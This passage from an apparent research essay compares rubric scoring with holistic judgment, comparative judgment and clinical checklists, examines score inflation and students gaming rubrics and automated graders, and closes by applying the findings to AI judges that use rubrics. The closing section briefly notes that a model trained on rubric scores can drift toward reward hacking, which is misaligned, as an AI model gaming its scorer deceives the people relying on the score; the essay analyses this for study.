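His argument resembles Meehl's broken-leg example, but Meehl could count how often such exceptions proved right. When a teacher's impression of an essay disagrees with a rubric's total, there is no outcome to show which was wrong. A rubric can also include a line for overall quality, much like the intuitive score in Kahneman's army interview.

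Diederich's readers judged whole papers without a list of criteria and hardly agreed, which counts against Sadler's view. Sadler can reply that recognizing quality depends on shared training, which the lawyers and natural scientists among those readers didn't have. That is reasonable, but it makes the judgment he defends harder to tell apart from a well-run rubric, which also comes with training and examples.

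Panadero and Jonsson (2020), in *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, concluded that much of the criticism rests more on argument and anecdote than on data. But the lack of strong evidence against rubrics doesn't show that their scores are right. Sadler is probably correct that every list of criteria is incomplete, but markers may not improve a score by going beyond the list. In fields where researchers could check scores against outcomes, equally weighted sums have often done better than overall judgments.

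### Comparative judgment

In comparative judgment, experts see two scripts and say which is better, rather than giving each a mark. The method builds on the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 argument that people are better at comparing two things than at placing one on a scale. A harsh judge and a lenient judge can pick the same script, so differences in severity don't matter.

A statistical model, usually one called the Bradley–Terry model, then gives each script a score that fits the results. If script A has score a and script B has score b, then

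chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

The chance is 50 percent when the scores are equal and 73 percent when the gap is 1. Suppose judges prefer A to B three times out of four, and B to C just as often. Each preference has odds of 3 to 1, which means a gap of about 1.1. The gap between A and C is then about 2.2, so A should beat C nine times out of ten, even if nobody has compared them.

Early reliability figures were very high. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, reported a reliability of 0.97 for 564 geography essays that 23 teachers and examiners had judged. The method was adaptive, meaning that the software used earlier results to choose which essays to pair next, so judges didn't spend time comparing an excellent essay with a terrible one.

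But Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment found by simulation in 2015 that adaptive pairing can inflate the reliability figure. Even random data can produce a figure above 0.8, according to the summary of his report, *The reliability of adaptive comparative judgment*. An essay that wins its first few comparisons by luck is then paired with other early winners, and the model credits it for facing strong opponents. It is rarely paired with early losers, though those comparisons might have shown that its lead was accidental. According to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024), these concerns led one company, Digital Assess, to make its pairing less adaptive, and the largest platform, No More Marking, to stop investigating its own adaptive scheme.

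The method can still be reliable with ordinary pairing. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analyzed 101 sets of judgments and found that ten comparisons for each piece of work are generally enough. They also recommend a minimum reliability of 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7. For 150 essays, ten comparisons each means 750 comparisons, since each comparison covers two essays. At three and a half minutes per comparison, the average in one study of GCSE essays, that would take about 44 hours. A single marker taking seven minutes per essay would need 17.5 hours.

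Kate Kelly, Mary Richardson and Talia Isaacs objected in 2022 that some supporters treat comparative judgment as valid simply because experts make the comparisons. They noted that studies define "expert" differently, that non-experts sometimes produce similar rankings, and that researchers often remove judges who disagree with the rest. Jones and Inglis (2023), in *The validity of comparative judgement*, agree that expert involvement isn't enough, and cite studies that tested the method against other measures. When mathematicians and people who had not studied mathematics since age 16 judged the same work, the non-experts' judgments were unreliable and agreed only modestly with the experts'. In studies of secondary students' mathematics, scores correlated with numeracy but not with skill in written communication, though among primary students they correlated with both.

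Removing the judges who fit badly is harder to defend, because it raises agreement whether they are careless or just value something different. If most judges belong to the mechanics school, a lone judge from the ideas school may look mistaken. Judges can also agree for bad reasons. In one of Jones and Inglis's own studies, expert judges said untidy presentation counted against a student's mathematics. Alastair Pollitt and Neil Murray found in 1996 that people comparing videos of spoken English were somewhat influenced by the speakers' personality, attractiveness and nationality.

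Students also learn less from a position in a ranking than from a rubric score, because it doesn't show them which part of their work lost marks. *Judges’ views on pairwise comparative judgement and rank ordering* (2022) lists this as a main disadvantage, along with uncertainty about how examiners reached their decisions. Some examiners apparently mark both scripts in the usual way and then compare the totals, against their instructions.

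### Checking essay marks against other work

A student's other work provides a partial check on an essay mark. Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, used 150 GCSE English essays that 17 examiners had each marked with a detailed mark scheme. Two other groups of examiners had judged the same essays in pairs. Benton and Gallacher checked every method against students' English Language coursework marks (available for 128 students) and their English Literature results (available for 121).

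| Method | Judgments per essay | Minutes per essay | Correlation with coursework | Correlation with literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One marker | 1 | 7 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| One marker, adjusted for severity | 1 | 7 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Average of two markers | 2 | 14 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Average of 17 markers | 17 | 119 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Principal examiner | 1 | not known | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Comparisons, random pairs | 13.4 | 24 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
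| Comparisons, adaptive pairs | 14.4 | 25 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

In this case, increasing agreement by averaging more markers also made the scores better at predicting how students did elsewhere, almost exactly as the Spearman–Brown formula would suggest. If one marker's reliability is 0.50, averaging two should raise the correlations by a factor of √(0.67 / 0.50), or 1.15, from 0.48 to 0.56 and from 0.54 to 0.62. For 17 markers the formula gives 0.66 and 0.74, and all four figures match the observed correlations.

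Adaptive comparisons had a reported reliability of 0.97 and random comparisons only 0.72, yet the adaptive scores were slightly worse predictors. This supports Bramley's warning about the reliability figure.

Benton and Gallacher also tested whether it helps to see two essays side by side. They took the pairs from the random comparisons and picked as the winner whichever essay had the higher mark from one of the 17 markers. These artificial comparisons predicted about as well as the real ones, with correlations of 0.56 and 0.65. The strength of comparative judgment therefore seems to come from collecting many judgments and combining them statistically. Comparative judgment took longer than three markers would have and predicted about as well as two. But the figure of seven minutes to mark an essay is a rough estimate from a questionnaire. If marking took 12 minutes, comparative judgment would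 have taken about as long as double marking.

The principal examiner's marks predicted about as well as the average of four or five ordinary markers would have. This could be partly luck, since there was only one such examiner and one set of essays, but it suggests that the choice of marker can matter as much as the number of markers.

These outside checks are limited because teachers and examiners also decided the coursework and literature marks, so any taste that English teachers share would make every method look better. No one in the study gave quick overall marks without a mark scheme, so the study can't show how much the rubric contributed. Benton and Gallacher suggest trying such marks, using an intuitive score from 1 to 10.

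Students also write better on some topics than on others, which no rubric or extra reader can correct. In 1966 Fred Godshalk, Frances Swineford and William Coffman had 646 students write five short essays each, and five readers gave every essay an overall mark. The total of these 25 marks had a reliability of 0.84 as a measure of writing ability, and would have reached 0.92 if only disagreement between readers counted as error. These two figures imply that one reading of one essay had a reliability of 0.26. Five readings would raise that to 0.51 if all were of the same essay and to 0.64 if each were of a different essay, so an examiner limited to five readings should use them on five essays.

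A test without any essays may predict writing ability better still. *Measurement of Writing Ability at the College-Entrance Level*, a 1952 report from the Educational Testing Service, compared essay tests with other kinds of test. A verbal test was highly successful, and the report called the results discouraging for anyone who hoped to develop reliable and valid essay exams.

### Checklists and global ratings in clinical exams

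Medical schools choose between rubrics and impressions when they test practical skills. In an objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, students perform a task at each of a series of timed stations, such as interviewing an actor who plays a patient. An examiner ticks off actions on a checklist, gives global ratings of how well the student did, or does both. Checklists were supposed to make the exam objective, but doctors who write them often disagree about which items to include and how much each should count, as *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations* points out.

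Glenn Regehr and colleagues tested both methods on 53 surgical residents, who performed simulated operations at eight stations. Two surgeons watched at each station. One filled in a checklist and then gave global ratings, and the other gave only global ratings. Reliability across stations was 0.79 for checklist scores, 0.85 for global ratings alone, and 0.89 for global ratings given after a checklist. At these reliabilities, an exam scored by checklist would need about 12 stations to be as reliable as an eight-station exam scored by global ratings alone.

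Checklist scores explained 58 percent of the variation in how many years of training the residents had. Adding the same examiners' global ratings raised this to 71 percent. Years of training are a doubtful standard, because some residents improve more than others and examiners may rate a resident higher for seeming senior. Independent evaluations of the finished operations, a better check, showed a very similar pattern, which is good evidence that the surgeons' global ratings measured something the checklists missed.

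In a 1999 study, Brian Hodges, Regehr and colleagues had 14 medical students, 14 residents and 14 family doctors each interview two actors playing psychiatric patients. The family doctors got the highest global ratings and the lowest checklist scores. A likely reason is that experienced doctors ask a few well-chosen questions and follow up the answers, while students work through everything on the list. On a 20-question checklist, a student who asks 16 of the questions but misses the point of the answers would score 16, while a doctor who finds the problem after 8 questions would score 8.

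However, the groups in Hodges's study did not differ significantly in how often they reached the right diagnosis. The low checklist scores may have been unfair to the doctors, but the diagnoses don't show that the doctors were better. They may have been better at other parts of the interview, such as putting the patient at ease, which diagnostic accuracy doesn't measure.

The pattern also seems to be unusual. Wood and Pugh looked for it in three rounds of a nine-station exam for internal medicine residents with one to four years of training. They found it in only one of the 27 stations, where global ratings rose with training but checklist scores did not. In 13 stations, both rose equally. The study suggests that checklists can track progress during training, but it can't rule out that they penalize doctors with decades of experience, because all the participants were residents. The type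 of item may matter too. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* found that a checklist with five-point items distinguished between levels of expertise among 45 doctors performing heart scans, and suggests that yes-or-no items would have done so less well.

In 2015, Jonathan Ilgen and colleagues systematically reviewed 45 studies that used both methods in simulations. The pooled correlation between scores from the two methods was 0.76.

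| Average reliability | Checklists | Global ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Between raters | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Between items | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Between stations | 0.69 | 0.80 |

Examiners agreed with each other about as well on global ratings as on checklists. Global ratings were much more consistent between items, but this is weak evidence for them because a halo effect would also produce it. Consistency between stations is stronger evidence, because if each station has its own examiner, one examiner's general liking for a student doesn't carry over to the next station, though a confident manner might impress all of them. Global scales are also more practical because the same scale works for many tasks, while each task needs its own checklist.

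Few of these studies check the scores against anything outside the exam, and the checks are often weak. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, a written knowledge test correlated at 0.27 with global ratings and 0.14 with checklist scores. The second correlation was not statistically significant, but with 142 participants, the difference between the two could easily be due to chance. A written test is also weak evidence of whether someone can handle an emergency.

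### What would settle the question

The essay studies vary too many things at once to show what a rubric adds. A better study would have 600 students write four essays each and randomly assign readers to score one essay per student by rubric, by overall impression, or by comparing essays. Each group would get the same total reading time, so a faster method could use more readers. In a fourth group, each reader would score a single criterion, which would show how much the halo effect reduces accuracy.

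A separate panel of perhaps 20 readers would mark the other three essays, half of them using the rubric and half not. The researchers would also collect the students' grades for written work a year later, from teachers who had not seen the scores. If the rubric scores agreed best with both halves of the panel and with the later grades, that would be strong evidence for the rubric. If each method's scores agreed best with those of the readers who used the same method, the remaining dispute would be about what good writing is, and more data on agreement would not resolve it.

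Researchers in medicine can use real outcomes. Robyn Tamblyn and colleagues followed 3,424 doctors who had taken Canada's clinical skills exam, and reported in 2007 that those with lower communication scores later drew more complaints from patients. In a similar study, examiners could watch recordings of doctors they don't know, with one group using checklists and another giving global ratings. Researchers could then compare both sets of scores with complaints and patient outcomes. The study should include doctors with 20 years of experience, since checklists are most likely to misjudge them.

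## Do people learn to satisfy published scoring criteria instead of doing better work?

Students who know how an examiner will mark an essay tend to write it differently. Researchers call the effect of an assessment on teaching and learning "washback", and it can be good or bad. A student who reads in a rubric that a good essay answers objections may start to think about objections, or may just add a sentence that begins "Some people disagree".

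In 1993 Charles Alderson and Dianne Wall complained that language teachers took washback, the influence of a test on teaching and learning, for granted, though hardly anyone had looked for it in classrooms. They split the idea into separate claims, including that a test influences what teachers teach and that it influences how they teach. *A critical review of five language washback studies from 1995-2007* lists these claims in an appendix. In Sri Lanka, Wall and Alderson found that a new English exam changed the content of lessons but hardly changed teaching methods.

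Messick (1996), in *Validity and Washback in Language Testing*, was more cautious than reformers who hoped that direct tests of a skill would almost automatically bring good washback, meaning good effects on teaching and learning. They reasoned that a student who practices for an essay exam has to write essays. Messick noted that the quality of teaching can differ from the quality of the test, so he advised test designers to check whether the test itself leaves out part of the skill or rewards something that isn't part of it.

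### A weak essay with full marks

Suppose a teacher asks students whether their town should ban cars from its center, and gives them this rubric in advance.

| Criterion | Points | A cheap way to earn them |
|---|---|---|
| States a position in the first paragraph | 2 | Turn the question into a statement |
| Gives three pieces of evidence | 3 | Mention any three facts |
| Responds to an opposing view | 2 | Write "Some people disagree, but they are wrong" |
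| Links paragraphs with transitions | 3 | Begin them with "First", "Moreover" and "In conclusion" |

One student writes that the town should ban cars because cars are noisy, Venice has canals and the mayor owns a bicycle. The essay dismisses the other side in one sentence, includes all the transitions, and gets 10 out of 10. A second student examines a nearby town that banned cars, asks whether its shops lost customers, considers whether a new bus line could explain the result, and reaches a position only at the end. It gets 0 for the position, 1 for evidence, 2 for the opposing view and perhaps 2 for transitions, a total of 5.

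Two markers could agree perfectly on both totals. But three of the four lines give marks for including something, regardless of its quality, and the first gives marks for where something appears on the page.

The same rubric might have worked quite well if students had never seen it. Suppose 40 of the 100 students in a year group are strong writers. Before the teacher publishes the rubric, 30 students respond to an opposing view, and 24 of them are strong writers, so including a response is a good sign of a strong writer. After the teacher publishes it, all 40 strong writers and 55 of the others include a response. Only 42 percent of the students who include one are now strong writers, barely more than the 40 percent in the whole group. The rubric may have helped some of those 55 learn to argue better, but the teacher can't tell which ones from the mark.

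### Comparing gains on two measures

Researchers check whether a higher score reflects learning by comparing the gain on the scored measure with the gain on another measure of the same skill, one that nobody had a reason to prepare for. A student who has become better at mathematics should improve on both, while a student who has only learned how to do well on one test should improve only on that test. Score inflation is the part of a gain that doesn't reflect better command of the subject.

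In an early example, published by Daniel Koretz and colleagues in 1991 and described in the British education magazine Tes, an American school district changed its test and third-grade mathematics scores immediately fell by half a school year. Four years later, scores on the new test had risen to the level last reached on the old one. The researchers then gave the old test to a random sample of classrooms, and scores on it had fallen by half a school year. Teachers seemed to have replaced preparation for the old test with preparation for the new one.

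A critic complains in *Source of Lake Wobegon* that the study named neither the district nor the tests, and that researchers in this tradition ignore deliberate cheating by educators. The anonymity does make the result harder to check. Cheating would also raise scores only on the test that matters to schools, so comparing two tests can show that scores are inflated without showing why.

Inflation doesn't require cheating. The National Research Council's *Incentives and Test-Based Accountability in Education* (2011) gives the example of a test that covers three quarters of a subject. Suppose teachers take time from the untested quarter. Students' command of each tested quarter rises by 8 points and their command of the other falls by 6. The test shows a gain of 8, but the gain across the whole subject is

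(8 + 8 + 8 − 6) / 4 = 4.5

Koretz calls this shift of effort "reallocation". He uses "coaching" for practice on features of a test that aren't part of the subject, such as eliminating obviously wrong answers to a multiple-choice question. The National Research Council says that teaching students to answer open questions according to the scoring rubric can also raise scores without raising mastery.

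The comparison has to be between gains, because the usual way of validating a test, by correlating its scores with those of another test, can miss inflation completely. Suppose three schools average 40, 50 and 60 on both a state test and an independent one. A year of coaching raises the state averages to 50, 60 and 70 and leaves the independent averages unchanged. The two sets of scores still correlate perfectly, even though the whole gain is spurious. For this reason, Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton argue in *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions* (2001) that traditional validation is inadequate when a lot depends on the scores.

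### Kentucky, Texas and New York

Kentucky introduced a test called KIRIS in 1992 and rewarded or penalized schools according to how much their scores rose. The test is a useful case for studying rubrics because it relied heavily on written answers, which markers scored against published standards. Its designers also drew on the framework of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that samples students in each state and has no consequences for schools. Real gains on KIRIS should therefore have shown up on NAEP.

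*The Validity of Gains in Scores*, a 1998 RAND report by Koretz and Sheila Barron, compared Kentucky's gains on its KIRIS test with its results on other tests. Fourth-grade reading scores on KIRIS rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation in two years, while NAEP reading scores fell slightly. For comparison, small classes raised third-grade reading scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation in a Tennessee experiment. Kentucky's mathematics scores rose on NAEP too, but only by about a quarter as much as on KIRIS and no more than was typical of other states. High school students' large KIRIS gains did not appear in their scores on the ACT, a college admissions test.

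In a survey, over half of teachers said that familiarity with KIRIS and work with practice materials had contributed a great deal to their schools' gains. Only 16 percent said the same of broad improvements in knowledge and skill.

Two other states show similar gaps. The figures are in standard deviations.

| State and subject | Years | Gain on state test | Gain on NAEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, grade 4 reading | 1992–1994 | about 0.75 | slightly below 0 |
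| Texas, grade 4 reading | 1994–1998 | 0.31 to 0.49 | 0.13 to 0.15 |
| New York, grade 8 mathematics | 2005–2009 | over 0.5 | under 0.1 |

The Texas figures come from *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000). On the state test, Black and Hispanic students gained more than white students, which suggested that schools were closing a gap. On NAEP, white students and students of color gained about equally. So inflated scores can mislead people about which students are improving, as well as by how much. The New York figures come from *Educational Measurement* (2026), a standard handbook.

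These states became famous partly because their gaps were so large. Reardon, Ho and Min (2026), in *Two Watches*, compared state tests with NAEP across more than 600 two-year trends from 2009 to 2024. State tests overstated NAEP gains by an average of 0.05 standard deviations every two years. Kentucky's gap in reading was roughly 15 times that. Even the average gap would matter if it lasted, since it would add up to a quarter of a standard deviation in ten years.

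Inflation may not explain all of the difference. Students might put more and more effort into the state test as its consequences grow. (A constant difference in effort would cancel out of the gains.) Weaker students might also begin to skip the state test. Or teachers might have taught the state's curriculum better, so that students really did learn more of the material that NAEP covers thinly. NAEP is also noisy. Reardon and colleagues estimate that only about half of the variation in its two-year trends is real, so a small gap in one state is weak evidence of inflation. Kentucky's reading gap is far too big to be noise, and the two tests overlap enough that a difference in content is an unlikely explanation.

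Kentucky replaced KIRIS in 1998, after researchers said its scores weren't accurate enough for judging schools, according to Education Week (2001). That same year, the state's fourth graders did better on the NAEP reading test than fourth graders had in 1994. Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, reports that the gain remained when a researcher allowed for students whom schools had excluded from the test. Some real improvement may therefore have come later, but that wouldn't validate the gains reported for 1992 to 1994.

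Accountability has also produced learning that shows up on independent tests. Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob estimated in 2011 that No Child Left Behind, the 2002 law that made such testing compulsory across the United States, raised fourth-grade mathematics scores on NAEP by about 0.23 standard deviations by 2007, but they found no clear effect on reading. Koretz, the best-known critic of accountability systems, accepts in Education Next's *A Realistic Perspective on High-Stakes Testing* that these systems caused part of the improvement in younger students' mathematics, though he thinks their harm outweighs it.

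### Writing for the marker

School tests show what happens to scores but little about the work itself. Mabry (1999) argued in *Writing to the Rubric* that rubrics make essay marking more uniform by making the essays more uniform. Students who followed the rubric tended to get higher marks for writing that she considered vacuous. She argues from examples rather than an experiment, so her article can't show how often this happens or whether the same students would have written better without a rubric.

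Torrance's *Assessment as learning?* (2007) described something similar in colleges and workplace training in England. His team interviewed more than 200 learners, as well as people who assessed them. Tutors broke qualifications down into explicit criteria, then coached students through drafts until they met each one. Torrance feared that "criteria compliance" was replacing learning. More students passed this way, which he acknowledged had some value for people whom schools had failed. But the study did not separately measure what students learned, so it is better evidence of a change in behavior than of a loss of learning.

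Les Perelman, a former director of a writing program at MIT, showed that an essay can get high marks from grading software without containing any argument. In 2014 he and some students built a program called BABEL, which takes up to three keywords and produces grammatical nonsense full of rare words. One BABEL essay on privacy got 5.4 out of 6 from a commercial grading program, along with positive comments on its focus and meaning. Other BABEL essays got high marks from e-rater, the program that the Educational Testing Service (ETS) uses on the GRE, an exam for graduate school applicants.

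ETS had known of the weakness for years. In a 2001 study by Donald Powers and colleagues, ETS explained to writing experts how e-rater worked and invited them to fool it. The experts found it easier to get marks that were too high than too low, and the most successful entry repeated the same text 37 times. Such automated graders count features that usually go with good writing, such as length and varied vocabulary. Like the transitions in the invented rubric, these features indicate good writing only until writers start adding them to raise their marks.

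Perelman's tests show what a determined attacker can do, but few exam candidates write pure nonsense. On the GRE, a human also reads each essay and would notice the nonsense. ETS researchers later built a filter to detect BABEL essays, but it may not catch essays from other programs. In 2018, Australian education ministers dropped a plan to have computers mark the national writing test, after Perelman had written a critical report for a teachers' union.

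Students can game human markers too. Perelman coached 16 students who were about to retake the SAT essay. Two people each spent a few minutes marking an essay. He told the students to fill the pages, use words like "plethora", and not worry about getting facts right, because markers had instructions to ignore factual errors. By his account, 15 of the 16 then scored above the 90th percentile. He had no comparison group, and some students improve on a second try anyway, but the result is still remarkable because his advice had so little to do with writing well. The College Board, which runs the SAT, made the essay optional in 2016 and ended it for most students in 2021.

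### Does sharing a rubric improve students' work?

Teachers usually hand out rubrics to explain what good work looks like. Jönsson and Prins, who edited *Transparency in Assessment*, report research in which explicit criteria improved performance, reduced anxiety and helped students plan and check their own work.

In a 2023 meta-analysis, Ernesto Panadero, Anders Jonsson and colleagues pooled the experiments on rubrics. Across 21 studies, students who used rubrics did better academically by 0.45 standard deviations, after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. That is enough to move an average student to about the 67th percentile. The effects on self-regulation and confidence were smaller and could have been due to chance, since only a handful of studies measured them.

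The result is encouraging, but how much it shows about learning depends on who scored the work and how. In a 2008 experiment by Heidi Andrade, Ying Du and Xiaolei Wang, 116 third and fourth graders wrote a story or essay. Some read a model paper and assessed their own drafts with a rubric, while the others listed criteria and revised without a rubric. The first group got higher marks, but the markers used the same kind of criteria that group had practiced with. The meta-analysis tested whether the effect varied with students' age, the number of criteria and several other factors, but it didn't test whether the effect depended on using an outcome measure independent of the rubric.

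A gain of 0.45 standard deviations could come from a change to one part of the essays, with the rest no better than before. Suppose marks on a 20-point rubric have a standard deviation of 4, and one line gives 3 points for responding to an opposing view. If seeing the rubric leads 60 percent of students to add a response they would otherwise have left out, the average rises by 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 points, which is 0.45 standard deviations. To tell whether those students have learned to argue or only to add a paragraph, a researcher would have to read what they added.

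Barbara White and John Frederiksen provided better evidence in 1998, from 12 urban science classes in grades 7 to 9. All the students learned physics by doing experiments and building models. In half of the classes, they also rated their own and each other's work on criteria such as reasoning carefully and being systematic. These classes produced better research projects, and their low-achieving students gained most. These classes also did better on a separate written test of how to carry out a scientific inquiry. The improvement was therefore not limited to the scored projects, though the same researchers designed the criteria and the test.

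The students in this experiment spent weeks discussing what the criteria meant and applying them to real work. A student who receives the assignment and rubric the night before the work is due may see only a list of criteria, without learning what they mean. Researchers could test which use of a rubric teaches students anything by having them write a second essay of a different type a month later, without a rubric, and giving it to readers who have never seen the first essay.

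### When imitation pays

Publicity alone can be enough to make people look for shortcuts to a higher score. Much of the writing on this subject blames high stakes, such as a school's funding or a student's degree depending on the score. It is plausible that more severe stakes bring stronger responses, but Koretz, in slides for the World Bank, describes the evidence for this as limited.

Predictability may matter more, because people can't prepare narrowly for what they can't foresee. Texas released its test questions and wrote new ones every year, but Klein and colleagues found that the format and content hardly changed. In New York and elsewhere, publishers could sell practice books for a test that nobody had seen yet. Rubrics are predictable by design, since teachers publish them so that students know what to expect.

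Choosing criteria that match what experts really want doesn't necessarily solve the problem, though experts often hope it will. Koretz argued in Education Week (2008) that well-matched tests have the problem too, and Kentucky's test was well matched. Students can neglect whatever a rubric leaves out, even if every line on it is relevant.

Gaming probably distorts a rubric line more when faking the skill takes much less effort than learning it. Learning to judge evidence might take a student a whole term, while adding three citations takes ten minutes, and a line that says "contains three citations" rewards both equally. A line that rewards correct arithmetic is harder to game, because the easiest reliable way to get unfamiliar sums right is to learn arithmetic. A committee could ask, for each line of its rubric, what a lazy but clever student would do to earn the points.

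Cutoffs also distort effort by drawing it toward whatever is closest to the line. When Chicago schools had to get students above a pass mark, students in the third and fourth tenths from the bottom gained the most. The lowest two tenths made no gains or fell back, and the top tenth gained little or nothing. Teachers had concentrated on the students close to the pass mark. A rubric that rewards students only for reaching the next level gives them the same reason to work on whichever criterion is closest to a boundary.

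### Remedies and their costs

Varying the task is the most direct remedy. If students don't know whether they will have to write a letter, a review or an argument, they have to learn to write. But some students will get a task that suits them better, and results will look worse in a year when the task is harder. Exam boards repeat some questions to keep scores comparable over time, and these are among the easiest to coach students for.

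NAEP avoids much of the problem by giving each student only a sample of a large pool of questions. Teachers can't drill the whole pool, and the test covers far more of the subject than any student could answer in one sitting. The method can show whether a state's schools are improving, but it produces no usable score for an individual, so it can't show whether a particular student should pass.

Derek Neal proposed measuring progress over time with a stable test that has no consequences, and judging teachers and schools with a separate test whose format changes every year. Koretz and Anton Béguin suggested hiding audit questions inside the ordinary test, some on neglected content and some on familiar content in an unfamiliar style. If students improve on the ordinary questions but not on the audit ones, the gain is suspect. *Educational Measurement* reports that a 2016 trial found this idea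 promising in theory but hard to fit into tests that were already full.

Examiners could also keep the criteria secret. That would prevent students from writing to the rubric, but also from learning from it. It would also be unfair, because students with experienced teachers or expensive tutors would find out what examiners like, while the others would have to guess. Publishing the criteria but withholding the questions is a better compromise, though it works only if the criteria describe quality. If they only require three facts, a student can prepare three stock facts without knowing the question.

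*Alignment, high stakes, and the inflation of test scores* (Koretz, 2005) recommends using several measures, setting attainable targets and restoring a role for professional judgment. On a rubric, that could mean a line for the essay's overall quality, which would have caught the essay about the mayor's bicycle. But such a line also allows markers' tastes and prejudices to affect the score, which a narrow criterion prevents. Students can also appeal a missing point for evidence more easily than an examiner's impression.

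A cheaper safeguard is to keep the published rubric and regularly check its scores against another measure. A school system could set an unannounced writing task every year for a random sample of 200 students and mix the essays from two years, so that readers don't know which year each one is from. If two people each spent seven minutes reading every essay, the 400 essays would take about 93 hours in all. The students might not try very hard, since nothing would depend on the result, but that matters only if their effort changes from year to year. With samples of this size, the system would reliably detect a discrepancy as large as Kentucky's but would usually miss one of 0.05 standard deviations, the average that Reardon and colleagues found. Detecting one that small in a single pair of years would take many thousands of essays.

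## What the human research predicts for AI judges that use rubrics

An AI judge that applies a rubric does much the same work as an exam marker, so the research on people should help predict how well the judge will do. But formulas beat experts under particular conditions, and AI oversight meets only some of them.

| Condition | Studies of people | AI judges with rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome to check verdicts against | Usually: arrests, grades, job ratings | For mathematics and code, but seldom for advice or writing |
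| Inconsistent judges | Yes, and their errors partly cancel out | Steadier judges, but with many errors in common |
| Cases that don't change in response to the rule | Mostly | Not while a model is training on the score |
| Items that predict the outcome | Often known, as with test scores | Rarely tested |

When the answer is known, a rubric can be very simple. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues point out in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) that checking a mathematics answer against the solution amounts to using a rubric with one criterion. Medical advice can usually be checked only against another expert's opinion. The people who wrote the rubric almost never learn what happened later, such as whether the patient recovered.

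The Illinois parole table went out of date in two years because the men changed. A model in training changes much faster, and in whatever direction raises its score, which can mean reward hacking instead of better answers. The evidence from fixed groups of applicants or patients therefore applies best to a judge that tests a finished model.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

AI judges are fairly steady from run to run. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared several judges on about 5,000 verdicts, each applying one criterion to one piece of work. Two of the judges were "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. One decision model, Jev, changed its verdict at least once in five runs on about 3 percent of the chemistry criteria. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI language model, was less steady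 in a small check, giving the same verdict twice in 71 of 82 cases.

Different AI judges also tend to make the same mistakes. On all seven sets of work with graded scales, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human raters. On essays by learners of English, the human raters put 36 percent of their scores in the top two levels, while Jev and three language models put at most about 4 percent there. Rao and Callison-Burch also found that on the 84 errors about which Jev was most confident, the three language models gave the same wrong answer 96 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent if their errors had been independent. Some of the answers counted as errors may be defensible, because the human raters had often disagreed about the same cases.

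Shared errors limit what a panel gains by adding judges, just as a halo limits what an essay marker gains by scoring more criteria. If half of the variation in each judge's scores is error and three judges share none of that error, the halo formula implies that 75% of the variation in their average score reflects real quality. If they share four fifths of their error, the figure falls to 54%, barely better than the 50% for one judge. Two judges who share that much error would correlate at 0.90 with each other, but each at only 0.71 with real quality.

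Rao and Callison-Burch found no panel of AI judges that was reliably more accurate than its best member. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), a majority vote of three AI judges matched experts' preferences 69 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the best single judge, though with 100 samples the difference could be due to chance. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which clarifying a rubric made AI judges agree more with each other about the quality of summaries but did not bring them closer to human raters. So agreement among AI judges is even weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement among essay markers.

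### The lens example with a steadier judge

Much of the advantage of formulas over people came from consistency, so a formula should help a steadier judge less, by an amount the lens equation gives. The admissions officer in the earlier example, whose consistency (Rs) was 0.8, could beat an imitating equation only if C, the value of departing from the usual weights, was above about 0.26.

Now give an AI judge equally good weights and an equally predictable outcome (G of 0.8 and Re of 0.7), but an Rs of 0.98. Inconsistency costs it

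0.8 × 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.011

and its departures add

C × √(1 − 0.49) × √(1 − 0.96) = C × 0.714 × 0.199 = 0.142 × C

The judge beats its own linear model as soon as C is above about 0.08.

| Rs | Validity lost to inconsistency | C needed to beat the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.112 | 0.26 |
| 0.90 | 0.056 | 0.18 |
| 0.95 | 0.028 | 0.13 |
| 0.98 | 0.011 | 0.08 |

Human experts had an average C of 0.17 in the pooled lens studies. An AI judge with the same C would have a validity of 0.573, and a linear model of that judge would have 0.560, so neither would have much of an advantage over the other. A linear model with the best possible weights would still do better, at 0.70, because a steady judge applies even its mistaken weights steadily.

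The 0.98 is an assumption, and repeatable verdicts alone would not make it true. A judge could give identical verdicts every time and still have a low Rs, for instance because it fails any medical answer that contains a dangerous dose, however good the rest is. No weighted sum can fully reproduce that policy, so replacing the judge with one would weaken a valuable safeguard while removing hardly any noise.

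### Four predictions

The human research, adjusted for these differences, suggests four results that experiments could contradict.

1. Explicit criteria help weaker judges most. Interviewers who didn't know a job could rate answers as well as people who did, once both had anchored scales. If strong judges gain just as much from a rubric, this is wrong.
2. Exact weights matter little, provided the criteria are relevant and point in the right direction. This fails if changing the weights affects accuracy as much as changing the criteria does.
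3. Adding up criterion scores beats an overall rating less often than it does with people. This fails if sums win nearly every time there is a winner, as formulas did against human experts.
4. People who override rubric scores will often be wrong, so someone has to score the overrides. This fails if records show that overrides reliably improve the scores.

### Rubrics as a training signal

Gunjal and colleagues ran the experiment that is relevant to most of these predictions. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer questions in medicine and science. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a second model, GPT-4o-mini, scored them. Training then made the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Each question had its own rubric, usually with seven or eight criteria.

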